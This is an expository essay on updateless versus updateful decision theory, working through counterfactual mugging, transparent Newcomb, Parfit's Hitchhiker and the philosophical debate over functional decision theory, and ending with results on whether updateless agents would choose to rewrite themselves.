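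A defender of self-locating probabilities can reply that 0.9 is still the right degree of belief, and that the mistake was to act on it without accounting for the 81 copies making the same guess for a single prize. The updateless procedure doesn't need this belief to choose a policy, but it doesn't refute the reply.

### Weights as degrees of caring

An updateless agent that sees a full box still gives weight to worlds in which the box is empty. If those weights were its current beliefs about which world is actual, it would be acting on beliefs it knows to be false. Dai has suggested instead that the weight of a world represents how much the agent cares about what happens there.

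When an agent's preferences about each world are independent of the others, a policy's expected utility is the sum of each world's weight times its utility, and only these products affect how policies rank. The gardener gives the world with a warning and a frost a weight of 0.20, and utilities of 8 if she covers the seedlings and 0 if she doesn't. A weight of 0.10 with utilities of 16 and 0 would contribute the same amounts, so we can't tell from her choices whether she thinks this world is likely or important. The same is true of an updateful agent's choices at any one time, but that agent revises its weights in response to evidence, as it should revise beliefs. Because an updateless agent never does this, its weights are more like basic values in this respect.

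*Towards a New Decision Theory* includes a case where the weights are hard to interpret as beliefs about which world is actual. Dai proposes that the default setting for a general decision theory should be Max Tegmark's multiverse, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. If all the worlds exist, an agent can't ask which one is actual, but it can still care more about some than about others.

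An agent that cares only about the actual world could follow the same rule for a different reason. It accepts that the other worlds have turned out to be impossible but treats the fixed calculation as its standard of right action, much as a person might keep a promise with nothing to gain by it. The formula and the action are the same in both cases.

Whether a prior can be mistaken depends on how we interpret it. The gardener's prior gives frost a total probability of 0.25. If that is a belief about the weather, it may be badly wrong, and an agent that never revises it will keep acting on the error. If it only expresses how much she cares about frosty worlds, it can't be factually wrong. The caring reading seems strange for the gardener, who presumably got her figure from past winters and would want to correct it if frosts proved twice as common. It is more plausible for weights that no experience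 could have informed.

### What an updateless agent does with information

Despite its name, an updateless agent responds to what it learns, because its policy specifies an action for each possible observation. In blackjack, for example, the policy has an entry for every hand. The cards a player receives don't depend on what she would have done with a different hand, so the best entry is the usual play for that hand. In an example from Dai's post, the agent predicts draws from an urn, and the best policy reproduces the effect of Bayesian reasoning.

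Martín Soto had portrayed updateless agents as afraid of learning. Yudkowsky replied that learning means responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted in that branch. He argued that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant of anything unless another agent is specifically punishing it for having learned.

Free information cannot lower an updateless agent's expected utility, as judged by its prior. Without an observation, the agent can only choose one action for all circumstances. If it will make an observation, it can still choose a policy of taking that action whatever it sees, and it can also choose policies that vary the action with the observation. Its best policy is therefore at least as good as its best single action. Unlike Good's proof, this argument works even when the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another. It assumes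 that others respond only to the agent's policy and not to the fact that it looked.

Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and admitted that he might have caricatured them. He was still concerned that such an agent must use its prior to decide in advance how much its actions should depend on what it later learns. More dependence lets the agent respond well to some situations, but may also let other agents exploit it. He argued that any rule for choosing the best amount of dependence must rely on some prior, so agents with different priors may choose policies that work badly together.

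## When the two choose alike and when they differ

The gardener covered her seedlings after a warning whether she conditioned first or followed a policy chosen in advance, and the inspector would also make the same guesses either way. A short proof shows why, and makes it easier to see what must change for the two procedures to disagree.

### Why they usually agree

Suppose the payoff in each possible world depends only on that world and on the action the agent takes there. Suppose also that the policy has no effect on how probable the worlds are, or on what the agent observes in them. The prior expected utility of a policy π is then

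EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(π(o), w),

where the sum runs over every world w, and o is what the agent observes in w. Each world belongs to exactly one branch, so we can add up the worlds branch by branch. Within the branch for o, the prior weight P(w) equals P(o) × P(w | o), by Bayes' rule, and the sum becomes

EU(π) = Σ P(o) × [Σ P(w | o) × U(π(o), w)].

The outer sum now runs over observations, and the inner sum over the worlds in each branch. The part in brackets is the posterior expected utility of the action π(o). It depends on no other entry of the policy, so changing the action after one observation doesn't affect the terms for the others. P(o) is a fixed positive number, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The total is therefore largest when every entry is the action with the highest posterior expected utility, which is the action an updateful agent would take.

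If two actions tie, the agents may choose differently, but neither does worse as a result. The proof doesn't cover observations with a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule gives no posterior for them, and an updateless agent can assign them any action without changing its total expected utility.

The inspector has four policies for her machine test. Each test result has a probability of 0.5, so a guess with an expected value of $80 after a "pass" adds $40 to the policy's expected value.

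| Policy | From the "pass" branch | From the "fail" branch | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "sound" | $40 | $10 | $50 |
| Always guess "faulty" | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| Guess as the test indicates | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Guess the opposite | $10 | $10 | $20 |

An updateless inspector compares the four totals and picks the policy that totals $80. An updateful inspector waits for the result and makes the same guess, because it has the larger figure in that result's column.

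When the split holds, choosing a policy also takes much less work. The gardener who remembers ten nights of forecasts had 2 to the power 2,046 policies to choose from. If she puts out fresh seedlings each night, each night's payoff depends only on that night's weather and what she does about it. She can then fill in the 2,046 entries separately, comparing two actions for each.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, also find that the two methods often coincide, because conditioning on what one observes is usually the best policy. They argue that when the methods differ, the agent that selects policies does better, since it can always choose to behave like an agent that conditions, and the reverse isn't always possible. This is right if "better" means higher expected utility under the prior. Under the posterior, the conditioning agent's action is best by definition,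 so the argument alone can't persuade someone who thinks the posterior is the right measure.

### Several moves in a row

The proof so far covers a single decision in each world. If the agent moves several times, an early action can change what it sees later, and the entries of its policy no longer contribute separately. A weaker form of the agreement still holds. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), a post by the LessWrong user AlephNeil, explains that an agent with a perfect memory can solve such a game by conditioning, working backwards from the end, as long as the game is sure to end and involves only the agent's own moves and chance events.

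Let a history h be a record of everything the agent has observed and done so far. When the game is over, the value V(h) of a history is its expected utility by the posterior. Before that,

V(h) = the largest, over the available actions a, of Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o),

where the sum runs over what the agent might observe next. An updateful agent that foresees its own later choices takes the action that achieves this maximum.

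No policy does better by the prior than the updateful agent's choices. A policy's entries for h and the histories that continue it matter only in worlds where the agent reaches h, and they don't affect whether it gets there. Replacing them with the best continuation therefore raises the policy's prior expected value by the improvement times the probability of reaching h. If we do this for the last decisions first and then work back one step at a time, the expected value never falls, and we end with the updateful agent's choices.

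Suppose the inspector's first test was free and the result was "pass". She can now buy more tests, one at a time, for $5 each. A second test doesn't raise her expected winnings, so an inspector who looked only one step ahead would refuse it and expect $80.

Working backwards gives a different answer. If the second test disagrees with the first, she is back at even odds. A third test would then raise her expected winnings from $50 to $80 for $5, so that position is worth $75. If the second test agrees, the probability that she is right rises to about 0.94, and she should stop because no third result could change her guess. The tests agree 68% of the time, so buying the second test is worth 0.68 × $94.12 + 0.32 × $75 − $5 = $83.

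An updateless inspector compares complete plans before the first test. Guessing on the first result is worth $80, buying two more tests whatever happens is worth $79.60, and buying a second test, then a third only if the first two disagree, is worth $83. She chooses the last plan, as the updateful inspector does.

Another player can replace chance here, provided that this player responds only to what the agent has actually done. Suppose the agent plays three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who cooperates at first and then copies the agent's previous move. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Cooperating throughout earns the agent 6 and defecting throughout earns 5, but cooperating twice and then defecting earns 7. An agent that knows the opponent's rule finds this plan by working backwards,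 and an updateless agent finds it by comparing policies.

Even in a repeated game, the Bayesian and updateless agents make the same choices, including any that leave them stuck, if they start with the same prior and their opponents react only to past moves.

The urn example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* shows an updateless agent appearing to learn. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability p that the next ball will be red. Its score then changes by log₂ p if the ball is red, or by log₂(1 − p) if it is white. The best possible score for a draw is zero.

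The possible worlds are the orders in which the balls might come out, all equally likely. The agent's predictions don't affect the order, and the score is a sum with one term for each prediction, so it can choose the prediction for each history separately. Take the history "red, red". Among all the orders that begin this way, the third ball is red in three out of eight. If a fraction r of the relevant orders continue with red, the average score for predicting p is

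r × log p + (1 − r) × log(1 − p),

which is largest at p = r. The best entry for "red, red" is therefore 3/8, the same probability that a Bayesian would reach by conditioning on the two draws. The updateless agent gets there without lowering the weight of any order that the draws have excluded.

In Dai's sample run, the predictions go from 0.5 to 0.444 and then 0.375, and the final score is about −7.98. The order of the balls doesn't affect that total, because there are 252 equally likely colour sequences and the best policy scores the logarithm of 1/252 on each. An agent that always predicted 0.5 would score −10.

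### What breaks the split

In the proof, P(o) stayed fixed while the policy varied, and each bracket contained only one entry. A predictor can break either condition. AlephNeil's post includes Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a traveller is stranded in the desert and a driver will take her to town only if he foresees that she will pay him once they arrive. AlephNeil values staying in the desert at 0 and reaching town at 10, and sets the cost of paying at 1.

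Once the traveller is in town, paying leaves her with 9 and refusing leaves her with 10, so an updateful traveller refuses. A driver who predicts perfectly foresees this and leaves her in the desert, so a policy of refusing is worth 0, while a policy of paying is worth 9. P(o), the probability that she observes the town, depends on what she would do there, so she can no longer disregard it as a fixed number.

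AlephNeil calls such a driver a "telepathic robot" because he responds mechanically to the traveller's strategy before she has carried it out, whereas the opponent who copied the agent's last move could respond only after that move.

When an agent has copies, the payoff in a single world can depend on two entries of its policy. In Dai's example, two copies each output A or B, and they get $20 in total if their outputs differ and nothing if they match. If this total were the sum of one number for the first copy's output and another for the second's, the totals for AA and BB would add up to the same amount as those for AB and BA, because both sums would contain the same four numbers. But the first pair adds up to $0 and the second to $40, so the total can't be split this way, and each copy has to consider what the other will do to find its best output.

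The twin prisoner's dilemma is a less clear case. An agent defects if it counts only the physical effects of its choice and cooperates if it counts the logical effects, but these agents disagree about how to calculate the consequences of a choice. Neither player has observed anything that would distinguish one world from another, so it makes no difference whether they condition. A test of updating itself has to give both agents the same method for calculating consequences.

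Imperfect memory breaks the split in a different way, because a single entry can apply twice in the same world. A driver has to pass two motorway exits that look alike, and on reaching one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. The first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If he continues with probability p each time he sees an exit, his expected utility is

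(1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − p) × 0 + p² × 2 = 1 − p + 2p².

The driver's expected payoff is 1 if he always leaves, 2 if he always continues, and less than 2 if he randomizes between them. An updateless driver continues. An updateful driver might also continue, but he could instead settle on always leaving. If he believes this is his policy, he concludes that any exit he sees must be the first. He expects that if he drove on, he would leave at the second exit and get 0, so he takes the first and gets 1.

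*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves that when agents don't remember earlier steps, the best policy by the prior always passes the test applied to the driver, in which no single choice looks worth changing by the agent's updated beliefs. A policy can pass this test without being the best one, as the driver who always leaves shows.

Finally, the split can fail even without a predictor, copy or memory lapse, if the value an agent places on an outcome in one branch depends on what happens in another. Suppose a gardener has one plot, will plant either roses or lilies, and wants each to grow in at least one possible world. Before planting, she sees a coin toss that divides the worlds into two branches. Her best policy is to plant roses after heads and lilies after tails, or the reverse. If she drops the tails worlds after seeing heads, she loses her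 reason for preferring one flower to the other. Dai's general utility function allows such preferences, and under them a policy's expected utility is not a sum over worlds.

### Counterfactual mugging

In the hitchhiker's problem, what the traveller would do in town affected her chance of getting there. In the best-known case where the two methods disagree, what the agent would do in one branch affects the payoff in the other, but not the chance of reaching either.

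A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid on heads and, if so, gives the agent $1,000. The agent knows all this, sees that the coin landed heads, and must decide whether to pay.

Suppose the predictor never makes mistakes and the agent's utility is measured in dollars. The policy of paying on heads is worth

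0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the updateless agent pays. An updateful agent has given the tails worlds a probability of zero. By its posterior, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so it keeps its money. Before the toss, though, it would have agreed with the updateless agent and accepted an offer to bind itself to pay. Whether paying is rational once the coin has landed is a further question, and the arithmetic doesn't settle it.

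Dai writes a version of the problem as a short program. The agent starts with $100 and the prize is $10,000, so an agent that would pay ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse has $100 either way. On tails, the program calls a prediction routine instead of requesting payment. The routine's result depends on what the agent would return if it saw heads, so an agent that has seen heads can't ignore the tails world.

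The predictor doesn't need to be perfect. Return to the $1,000 prize, and suppose the predictor is right with probability q, whether the agent is one that would pay or one that would refuse. The two policies are then worth

paying: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × q × $1,000 = $500q − $50,

refusing: 0.5 × (1 − q) × $1,000 = $500 − $500q.

Paying is better when $1,000q is more than $550, which happens when the accuracy q is above 0.55. At exactly 0.55, both policies are worth $225. With Dai's prize of $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

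If the two kinds of error are not equally likely, whether paying is better depends on the difference between two probabilities, not on overall accuracy. Let s be the chance that an agent who would pay gets the prize after tails, and t the chance that an agent who would refuse gets it. Paying is better when (s − t) × $1,000 is more than $100, so s must exceed t by more than 0.1. A predictor that rewards 12% of those who would pay and 1% of those who would refuse meets this condition, even though it is wrong about most of the payers.

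### Which observation the predictor simulates

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, these results can depend heavily on the predictor's method. An updateful agent sees that one box holds $1,000 and the other holds either $1 million or nothing, and it takes both boxes either way.

An updateless agent's choice depends on which situation the predictor simulates. In the version discussed earlier, the predictor simulates the agent seeing the second box full. It could instead simulate the agent seeing that box empty, or simulate both situations and fill the box only if the agent would leave the $1,000 in both cases. With a perfect predictor, the four policies have these payoffs.

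| If full, take / if empty, take | Predictor simulates "full" | Predictor simulates "empty" | Predictor checks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second only / second only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Second only / both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both / second only | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Both / both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor simulates the agent seeing a full second box, the agent should take only that box when it is full. What the agent would do on seeing an empty box makes no difference, because it will never see one. If there is any chance of error, though, the agent should take the $1,000 when the second box is empty, since the predictor doesn't consider that choice.

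If the predictor simulates "empty", the best policy is to take both boxes when the second is full and to leave the $1,000 when the second is empty. The updateless agent now agrees with the updateful one about the full box but disagrees about the empty box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, this policy is worth $990,990 on average, but one time in a hundred the updateless agent finds the second box empty and gets nothing.

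The claim that UDT takes one box in transparent Newcomb is incomplete unless it specifies which observation the predictor simulates the agent seeing. The updateless agent gives up money only when it sees that observation, because the prediction depends only on what it would do then.

### Predictors as copies

A predictor that simulates the agent creates something very like another copy of it. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call both predictors and copies "dependants", meaning parts of the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. They then ask whether an agent that conditions and counts only the physical effects of its action could still follow the policy that looks best under the prior. It might if it gave weight to the possibility that it is one of the simulations.

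One example is the ordinary Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can't see into the second box, with a predictor that is right 75% of the time. Taking only the second box is worth an expected $750,000, and taking both is worth an expected $251,000. The predictor could work by tossing a coin, filling the second box at random on heads. On tails, it would simulate the agent and fill the second box if the simulated agent leaves the $1,000.

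An agent facing the boxes might therefore be real or simulated. Leaving the $1,000 gets the real agent $1 million if the choice is made in the simulation, and costs the agent $1,000 if it is real. Cooper and colleagues explain that the probability of being the simulation is either 1/4 or 1/3, depending on a disputed rule for dividing belief among copies. Taking only the second box is worth $249,250 more than taking both at 1/4, and about $332,667 more at 1/3, so the agent leaves the $1,000 under either rule.

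The same reasoning works for counterfactual mugging if, after tails, the predictor runs a simulation of the agent and shows it a coin that has landed heads. An agent that sees heads is then equally likely to be the real agent after heads or the simulated one after tails. If it wants the real agent to have more money whichever it is, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450, the same as an updateless agent calculates from its prior.

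Cooper and colleagues prove that a generalized version of this method always allows the policies that are best according to the prior, as long as the dependants' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities of choosing each action. Like the forgetful driver, the agent may also find worse policies acceptable. If a dependant's behaviour changes abruptly at some point, then in some problems no reasonable set of beliefs about being a simulation makes the method allow the best policies.

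The approach is most convincing when the predictor runs a simulation that has the agent's experiences. A predictor might instead study the agent's past choices or its code. Cooper and colleagues suggest that even then an agent could identify with whatever is bound to act as it does, but this requires the agent to believe that it might be a prediction in someone else's mind. An updateless agent doesn't need that belief, but it has to give weight to worlds it knows are not actual.

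### Gains in every branch and gains at another's expense

Demski divides the cases where updateless choice is beneficial into two types. In "all-upside" cases, the agent that decides is better off for choosing as its earlier self would have wanted. In "mixed-upside" cases, the agent that decides is worse off, and the benefit goes to another possible version of it that it no longer believes is real.

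His example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor has predicted. If it does so and treats the prediction as fixed, it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the second box empty. An agent that chooses without using the prediction can take only the second box and get the $1 million. His example of a mixed-upside case is counterfactual mugging, since the agent that pays after heads gets nothing back.

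A blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein seems to belong with the all-upside cases, at least while the predictor is perfect. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost a wealthy trading agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. The virus would hurt the researcher too, so the researcher releases it only if the agent would pay. After the release, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an updateful agent pays. An agent whose policy is to refuse never faces the virus and loses nothing.

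If the researcher can make mistakes, the blackmail problem starts to resemble the mugging, because the better policy now loses money in one branch. Suppose the researcher misjudges either kind of agent with probability e. In millions of dollars, a policy of refusing then has an expected cost of 150e, and a policy of paying has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − e), so refusing is better as long as e is below 0.4. But in the branch where the researcher misjudges it, which may be very improbable, an agent that refuses loses $150 million, while the same mistake would have spared an agent that pays.

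Demski considers the all-upside gains more objective, and thinks a decision procedure could offer good general guarantees of getting them. The mixed-upside gains depend entirely on the prior. In the mugging with a perfect predictor, paying is the better policy only if the prior probability of heads is below 10/11. An updateless agent that started with a probability of 0.95 would calculate that paying contributes −$95 in expectation from heads and $50 from tails, and would refuse to pay, just as an updateful agent does. One can design a procedure that gets the all-upside gains and gives up the others, and Demski suggests that the two may need separate mechanisms.

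## Whether choosing an action and choosing a policy are rival answers

In the counterfactual mugging, paying after heads loses $100 under the agent's posterior, while a policy of paying has an expected value of $450 under its prior. Both figures are correct, so perhaps the two procedures are not competing, and conditioning may be used to choose the best act now while updateless choice is used to choose the best kind of agent to be.

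### The case for two questions

Much of this argument has been about functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent compares what would happen if its decision algorithm gave one output or another. If a predictor has simulated that algorithm, the agent treats the prediction as depending on its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that its followers get more utility than followers of causal decision theory (CDT), which evaluates an act only by what it would cause.

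In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) replied that proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) hadn't made clear what they were evaluating. Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right, from a decision procedure, a method for choosing. In chess, the aim is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Causal decision theory (CDT) is a criterion for acts. The claim that FDT agents prosper is about which decision procedure is better to have, so MacAskill concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT.

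He suggests applying CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may then be the right act even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates, because other people notice who cooperates and offer cooperators more opportunities. He also doubts that FDT is the best decision procedure, because which procedure is best depends on the world. For example, nobody should adopt FDT where people burn its followers at the stake. For a human brain, the best procedure would be a collection of rough heuristics.

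In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Cole Wyeth distinguishes three kinds of theory, which he would make separate fields. Action theory is the study of the best action, and policy theory is the study of the best policy when the environment may read that policy directly. Agent theory is the study of the best way to physically build an agent, so it also has to consider limits on computing power. Wyeth points out that people can't rewrite their own brains in any detail, so they can't apply results about the best possible program to themselves.

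The trouble with these divisions is that the agent facing the predictor can only hand over the $100 or keep it, and if it keeps the money, it never had a policy of paying. Some philosophers also offer policy-based theories as answers to the question about acts. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a version of CDT that evaluates policies and does not condition on some observations. Barnett presents it as an account of which action is rational, and treats what to program into an AI as a separate question.

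Similarly, in ethics, rule consequentialists answer the question "What if everybody did that?" by evaluating rules instead of acts. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* proposes to keep evaluating acts but change the decision theory that selects them. Such decision theories conflict with CDT about what to do, so distinguishing the two questions doesn't remove the disagreement.

### Whether faring better makes an act rational

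MacAskill's main example against FDT is a choice between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if the agent takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted the agent would take Right. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another prediction.

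An FDT agent takes Left. MacAskill finds this absurd, and holds that an agent that knows exactly what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best result. If the simulated agent sees the same note, then by the prior, a policy of taking Left brings a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, and a policy of taking Right almost certainly costs $100. Left is therefore the better policy for any agent that values its life at less than $10²⁶. Demski commented that the choice is optimal according to the probabilities that define the problem. Under MacAskill's principle, those probabilities are irrelevant once the agent has read the note.

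MacAskill also argued that judging choices by the prior gives silly results in ordinary life. Suppose he expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but tasted both and preferred hummus. The prior seems to favour avocado. Demski answered that the best policy by the prior is to take whichever sandwich one turns out to like. This reply succeeds because what he would eat in one branch has no effect on his lunch in the other.

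Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a commentary on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, describes a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and nothing like this will ever happen to the victim again. Functional decision theory (FDT) favours refusing, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

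Schwarz accepts that refusers fare better in one sense. Suppose ruin costs $100,000, and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay but only one in a million of those who would refuse. Payers lose $1 each, and refusers lose 10 cents on average. But among people facing the blackmailer, payers lose $1 and refusers lose $100,000. Schwarz says an engineer building an agent would care about the average over a lifetime. Even then, the engineer could build a CDT agent that refuses because it values its pride too much to give in to blackmail.

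In a comment the following year, Schwarz proposed testing theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. He thought that selfish CDT agents would generally do better on this test, but acknowledged that he could not prove this test was the more adequate one. The central question is therefore whether we should consider how an agent came to face a problem when we assess its choice.

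### Decision problems as something one puts an agent into

Demski argued in 2026 that updateful and updateless theories are rivals. He thinks the view that they answer two different questions relies on too narrow an idea of a decision problem, one that includes only the agent's beliefs and values at the moment of choice and the actions available then. Demski calls this a decision-point, and defines a decision procedure as a function from decision-points to actions.

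A decision problem, in his sense, is another function, which takes a decision procedure and returns a world and a utility, possibly with some randomness. The problem can call the procedure several times, at different decision-points, but has no access to the procedure's code.

The counterfactual mugging fits this definition well. After heads, the agent hands over $100 if the procedure answers "pay" at the decision-point "the coin landed heads". After tails, the procedure's answer at that same decision-point determines whether the agent receives the prize.

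We can also use the definition to tell when a procedure can't face a problem as described. In the standard Smoking Lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. People who smoke therefore get cancer more often than people who don't. A CDT agent who enjoys smoking will smoke whether or not it has the lesion. Among a thousand such agents, smoking would have no connection with cancer, so the statistics in the problem would be false of them.

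A problem is calibrated for a procedure when the beliefs it gives the procedure match what happens when the procedure is used. Demski thinks it is unfair to give a procedure false beliefs and then criticize its choice. He describes two kinds of calibration.

Observation calibration requires the agent's beliefs to match the frequencies among worlds where its observation is true. In the mugging, an agent that observes heads can be certain of heads, because the coin landed heads in all those worlds. If the coin lands tails, the predictor may still consult the agent at that same decision-point.

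Subjective-state calibration requires an agent's beliefs to match the frequencies across all occasions when its procedure is consulted in that state of belief, including those a predictor only imagines. In the mugging, half of these occasions come after tails. The agent may therefore believe only that the coin appears to have landed heads, and must give heads a probability of 0.5. An updateful agent that wants the real agent to have more money will then pay, just as it did when it thought it might be a simulation.

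Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general. It allows a predictor to imagine an agent that is certain of something false, and many of the problems that motivate UDT involve such predictors. He admits that he might later decide the two conditions can express the same problems. If we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average performance, UDT is optimal.

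Schwarz could reply that this definition builds in the engineer's question, because it averages over everything that happens when we put a procedure into a problem. He declines to do that when he asks whether the victim should pay. Barnett, on the other side of the debate, raises the related difficulty that a designer may dismiss a problem because the agent would never face it, but someone offering a theory of ideal rationality cannot. Demski, by contrast, usually counts it in a procedure's favor when a problem cannot arise for that procedure.

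His other argument doesn't depend on design. In nature, he observes, an agent is a large collection of parts and behaviors that serve shared purposes, as a shark's skin helps it glide through water. One agent's decisions should therefore not work against each other, and good advice should not set them in conflict. One precise definition is that decisions conflict if some other procedure would be better from the standpoint of every decision-point involved. By this definition, the copies' decisions conflict when each presses the $100 button, because both could have pressed the $200 button.

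An agent that refuses to pay in the mugging doesn't fail the test, since paying is worse from the perspective of an agent that has seen heads. Demski accepts this and suggests that an agent might treat which world is real as part of what it should value, in which case it may reasonably refuse to pay. In this view, which he says is unfinished, full updating and full updatelessness are two extremes. Decisions can share a purpose without being updateless, so the argument supports UDT less strongly than the argument from average performance does.

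Demski also concedes that UDT needs a prior to produce an action, whereas CDT needs only the decision-point. The decision problem doesn't supply that prior. Suppose two muggings differ only in the coin, which is fair in one and lands heads 95% of the time in the other. Judged by the prior, the agent should pay in the first and refuse in the second. If its present beliefs record only that the coin landed heads, it is at the same decision-point in both and can't tell which answer is right. UDT therefore identifies the best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem but doesn't give one procedure that is best for all of them. Demski thinks one of the main philosophical questions for UDT's supporters is what the prior should be in real life, including which mathematical truths it should contain.

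### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Updateful agents can want to commit in advance, which is another reason to think something is wrong with them. How serious the problem is depends on how the agent plans, and philosophers distinguish three ways of planning.

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow it, but reconsiders at each step. A sophisticated chooser works out what it would do later and picks the best plan it would actually carry out. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and sticks to it even when a fresh evaluation would favor another action.

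Suppose that before the coin toss in the mugging, each agent can pay $50 for a device that will force it to pay after heads. The predictor is perfect and takes the device into account.

| Way of choosing | Buys the device? | After heads | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No, because it expects to pay anyway | Refuses | $0 |
| Sophisticated | Yes, because it foresees that it would refuse | Pays because of the device | $400 |
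| Resolute | No, because it will keep to its plan | Pays | $450 |

Only the naive chooser abandons a plan. If no device is for sale, the sophisticated chooser plans to refuse and then refuses, so it is dynamically consistent in the sense that it does what it planned. But it would still pay up to $450 for the device, so it is inconsistent under the LessWrong wiki's definition, which depends on whether an agent would have committed to a different choice. The claim that updating leads to dynamic inconsistency may therefore mean either that the agent breaks its plans or that it would like to bind itself, and only the second is true of a sophisticated updateful agent.

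An updateless agent behaves like the resolute chooser in this example, but it doesn't need to have made a plan. If it first hears about the mugging after the coin has landed heads, it still pays, because the policy of paying has higher expected utility under its prior. A resolute chooser in the same position might have no earlier plan to keep.

In a LessWrong discussion of these terms, Wei Dai suggested a different test, which he called self-endorsement. A decision theory passes if an agent that uses it would keep it even when able to rewrite itself to use any other. Philosophers have a similar notion of a self-recommending theory, which Richard Pettigrew defines as one that permits choosing itself when it is used to choose a decision theory.

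A sophisticated updateful agent seems to fail Dai's test. Before the toss, it would rewrite itself into an agent that pays after heads. Once it has seen heads, it has no reason to make that change, so the kind of agent it would become depends on whether it can rewrite itself before the toss or only after seeing heads.

It's not obvious that failing the test is a defect. Another participant in the discussion suspected that defining stability as having no need for commitments begs the question, and asked why instability in that sense should count against a theory. MacAskill and Schwarz both allow that an agent can have good reason to acquire a disposition that will later produce irrational acts. On their view, it is rational to buy the device, but that is no evidence about whether an unbound agent should pay. Self-endorsement matters more to someone who wants to build an agent that will keep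 its design.

### Would an updateless agent leave itself alone?

If updateful agents would rewrite themselves, the comparison favours updateless agents only if updateless agents would not rewrite themselves too. When Demski defended open-minded UDT in 2024, he knew of no proof that they wouldn't. In March 2025, he, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport offered some preliminary proofs in *Understanding Trust*. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time.

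Their simplest result concerns UDT 1.1, the version that compares whole policies. Some policies include actions that rewrite other entries of the policy. For each such policy, they define an effective policy that produces the same outward behavior without any rewriting. If the original policy has a robot change its own circuits with a soldering iron, the effective policy has it pretend to do so and then act as the changed robot would have acted. They assume that only effective behavior affects utility, an assumption they call Policy Fairness. Every self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that modifies nothing, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it may be indifferent.

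No such theorem could hold without a fairness assumption, because the environment could punish agents for leaving themselves unchanged. The same issue arises in arguments over FDT. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) gives the example of a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reader replied, much as Leong had argued, that one can construct a similar world against any decision theory. Policy Fairness excludes this case because the government punishes people for a belief, whatever they do.

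Demski and his coauthors find this first theorem unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 chooses every entry at once, so no part of the agent has to trust another. A realistic agent has to do new thinking in each situation and can't predict all of its later choices in detail. So they turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses one entry at a time using the prior.

This version sometimes has a reason to rewrite itself, because choosing one entry at a time can leave both copies pressing the $100 button. A copy that could rewrite the other's entry would do better by pressing the $200 button and making the other press it too.

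One of the theorems avoids this by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good on its own. The paper acknowledges that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. A more informative theorem replaces the assumption with five others. Suppose an agent is considering a rewrite on Monday that would determine what it does on Tuesday.

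- Each rewrite changes exactly one other entry of the policy and can't set off further rewrites.
- Rewriting on Monday is worth the same as only pretending to rewrite and then taking the fixed action on Tuesday anyway.
- If Tuesday's action comes from the best pair of actions for the two days, the agent expects at least the value of that best pair, even if it doesn't know which action this will be.
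- Tuesday's best action, considered alone, is the one that belongs to the best pair.
- The agent knows that on Tuesday it will choose by UDT 1.0.

In the proof, the rewrite is worth no more than the best pair of actions without a rewrite. The agent expects its usual rule to choose the second action of that pair on Tuesday. It can therefore do at least as well by taking the first action on Monday and leaving Tuesday's choice to that rule.

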